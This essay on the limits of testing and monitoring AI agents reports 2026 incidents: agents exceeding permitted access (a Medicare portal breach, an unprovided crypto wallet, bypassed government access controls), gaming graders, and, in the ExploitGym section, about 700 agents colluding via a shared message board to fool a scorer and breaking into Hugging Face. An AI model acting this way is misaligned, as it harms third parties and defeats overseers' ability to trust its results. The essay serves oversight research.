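On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. The agent ran without the safeguards that public models usually have.

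OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed the Australian government on 10 September, at an address for tip-offs from the public. In *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, Coker (2026) reports that Australia's prime minister criticised the delay and the way OpenAI gave notice.

By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of agent misbehaviour. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) notes that most happened in May or June and that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one case, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and used it to pay for something its task required. The model questioned whether it had permission, then reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

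The wallet closely resembles the colleague's login in Lim and Neo's audits, which the tested models occasionally used. An audit of that kind could plausibly have exposed the inclination. The Medicare breach is harder to stage because the agent needs a system with a flaw it can exploit. The security company Irregular came closer in an experiment that built a fictional company with real servers and gave agents routine tasks such as document research. In some runs, the agents attacked the fictional company's systems. These comparisons don't prove that the particular OpenAI models would have failed the tests.

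In another of the 19 cases, an agent got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data, questioning several times in its reasoning whether this was ethical. The task's automated grader did not consistently flag the conduct and marked some of the answers correct. More runs would not have helped, because the run already contained the failure and the grader sometimes passed it.

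### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

The largest of these failures happened during an evaluation. In early July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data (the "flag") as proof. Each agent was supposed to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what they did from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

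1. Some tasks were impossible, because nobody could exploit the program through the specified flaw. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat.
2. They noticed traces of other agents in a shared service for installing software and turned it into a message board. About 1,200 agents eventually used it.
3. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags. But they believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, so they worked together on fooling the scorer.
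4. Hoping to learn how the scorer worked, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part.

The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent obtained the flag, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds several causes. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Training had rewarded some complex forms of cheating. Agents also adopted one another's goals. One agent recognised that it should not attack an outside company and paused, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO". Others saw what was happening and refused to join.

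ImpossibleBench already tested for the first step, cheating on impossible tasks, and its results suggest giving agents an explicit way to stop. An OpenAI team had also noticed the second step, message-board activity and forbidden internet access, in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in July did not learn of its significance. A better test would not have fixed that. The later steps are different because tests that run each agent alone leave out the contact between agents that made the attack possible.

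### What a clean test result proves

When a test finds nothing, the tester can still calculate how common a failure might be. By the same reasoning as for repeated attacks, if independent runs each fail with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If the true rate were above the bound, a test of this size would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

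| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound | Failures this allows in a million sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The bound is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower, but it restricts what a small test can show. For example, GPT-5.6 Terra obeyed Lim and Neo's explicit rule about locked files in all 100 audits, but that result is still consistent with violations in up to about one in 33 similar sessions.

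The same formula gives the number of runs needed to find a rare failure. To have a 95% chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 failure at least once, a tester needs

1 − 0.9999ⁿ = 0.95, so n ≈ 30,000.

With 1,000 runs, the chance of seeing the failure at least once is about 10%. With Anthropic's roughly 2,900 audits per model, it would be about 25% if every audit offered the same opportunity for the failure.

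These figures also assume that the grader recognises every failure. If it recognises only half, 1,000 clean verdicts are consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.6%, and the tester needs about 60,000 runs to detect the 1-in-10,000 failure. This concern is realistic because Zhong and colleagues' judges missed a large share of the cheats on repository tasks. False alarms also become a burden at this scale. On average, 30,000 runs would include three real failures of this kind, while a judge that wrongly flags 1% of good runs would raise about 300 false alarms.

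### Why the real uncertainty is larger

Testers often run the same scenario many times, or use several versions of it. Suppose a tester runs 20 scenarios 50 times each and sees no failures. If the scenario completely determines what the agent does, the 1,000 runs provide only 20 independent results, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 14% instead of 0.3%. The correct bound is usually somewhere between these figures, but a test with no failures can't show where, because every run had the same result.

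Repeating the same situations also makes rare failures harder to find. Suppose an agent fails in only one situation out of every 1,000, and then only one time in ten, for an overall failure rate of 1 in 10,000. A tester who runs 30,000 different situations once each has about a 95% chance of seeing the failure. With the same number of runs split among 20 situations, 1,500 each, the chance is about 2%, because the 20 probably don't include one that triggers the failure.

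The July agents show how strongly runs can depend on one another. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. An agent that never found the board would have had no attack to join, so a tester who ran 1,000 isolated agents and saw no failures would have learned almost nothing about the risk to Hugging Face.

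A 3/n bound also assumes that the test resembles real use, because it applies only to the kind of sessions the tester sampled. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. The tendency could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's production harness and instructions. A result from the bare research setup would therefore greatly overstate the risk to ChatGPT's users, and a result from the production setup would understate the risk inside OpenAI. If it understated that risk 100-fold, a bound of 0.3% should have been 30%. Evaluation awareness can also make a test understate risk.

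Adding runs corrects neither problem. A tester with a fixed budget will often learn more by testing new and more realistic situations than by repeating the same ones, even though the number of runs, and so the apparent precision, is the same either way.

### What a short test of one agent leaves out

**Other agents.** Agents in contact with each other can copy a teammate's cheat, as Vaid found, and can also divide the work. Some of the July agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own task but give the others useful information. METR thinks the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even given a long time. Testing agents separately therefore underestimates both their abilities and their willingness to misbehave.

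Lim and Neo's audits lasted at most three exchanges, while some July agents worked for days. If an agent had a constant 1-in-10,000 chance of failing each hour, its chance of failing over 72 hours would be about 0.7%. The hourly risk may also rise during a run. OpenAI found that agents took riskier approaches as they put more effort into tasks they could not solve, and that its models remembered instructions less well in long runs. A long run can also fail through a series of steps that each look acceptable, so a tester who grades single actions may miss the failure.

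When a model simulates the environment, the agent can find only the weaknesses that the model includes. The agents in the July evaluation used flaws that nobody at OpenAI had known about, and their shared software service connected runs that testers thought were separate. A test on real but isolated machines can include such weaknesses by accident, which makes it more informative but also more dangerous, as the July evaluation showed.

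A harness update can add a tool, remove an approval step or replace the standing instructions without changing the model. In August, OpenAI reported that its models had reached the public internet during security tests run by outside evaluators, under settings with fewer safeguards than ordinary deployment. Results for one setup are only a starting guess for another, so testers need to rerun at least the most important tests after a harness update.

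### Watching agents at work

Monitoring covers far more situations than testing does, and no tester has to invent them. A failure that happens once in 10,000 sessions will happen about 100 times in a million, so even a monitor that misses half of them should find about 50. Monitoring can also stop some failures before they do harm.

OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that monitors customers' agents. The system reviews an agent's reasoning and actions where mistakes could do serious harm, such as deleting data or transferring sensitive information, and it can stop the conversation. OpenAI warns that the system can miss problems and flag legitimate work, and advises customers to keep human approval for important actions. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) reported gaps in the separate system that OpenAI had used to monitor its own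 agents.

OpenAI also has judge models look for past ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened, then check whether the model had done something wrong. This can reveal kinds of failure that nobody has listed. But like Tang and colleagues' count of complaints, it misses faults that users don't notice.

OpenAI already monitored most internal use of coding agents, but not the July evaluations. It concludes that the system it had in late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI had studied the incident closely by then, so this is weaker evidence that the system would catch an unfamiliar failure. Monitors that read a model's reasoning may also become less useful. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI found a substantial decline in how much GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning can reveal about misbehaviour.

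After pausing its long-running model, OpenAI added a monitor that follows the entire session. Stephen Casper of Harvard told Scientific American that this kind of oversight should be standard. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct. OpenAI rated everything the safeguards missed as low severity, but one miss was a command to end every process the model had permission to end. Rating that command by its outcome seems too generous, since it did no damage only because it timed out.

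OpenAI also built new tests from the failures, and it reports that improving the model on them made it safer in use. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the safeguards but objects that making such incidents rarer may leave a model still willing to get around its restrictions. The evidence so far can't settle this. OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks after restoring access, but without the number of sessions, nobody can calculate how common it could still be.

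### Who can see the records

The developer usually has the broadest view, though users' privacy settings limit what it may search. A company that deploys an agent can keep logs of its own sessions, but it can't see whether the same failure happened to other customers. Outside researchers mostly depend on an invitation. For the July investigation, METR and Redwood Research sent three people to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report discloses. There was so much material that the investigators had to rely heavily on AI agents to read it, and they say those agents were often unreliable.

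Sometimes an agent leaves traces in public. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. Researchers could not have found a comparable failure in a private repository this way.

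Tyler Johnston of the watchdog group the Midas Project told Fortune in September that existing US transparency laws would not cover such events, and that voluntary disclosure has limits. METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' own investigations, according to The Decoder.

Parekh (2026), in *Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood*, cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in late September. OpenAI's 19 published cases are therefore probably a small selection, and they can't be used to calculate a failure rate, which would require the total number of failures found, the number of sessions searched and an estimate of how many failures the search missed.
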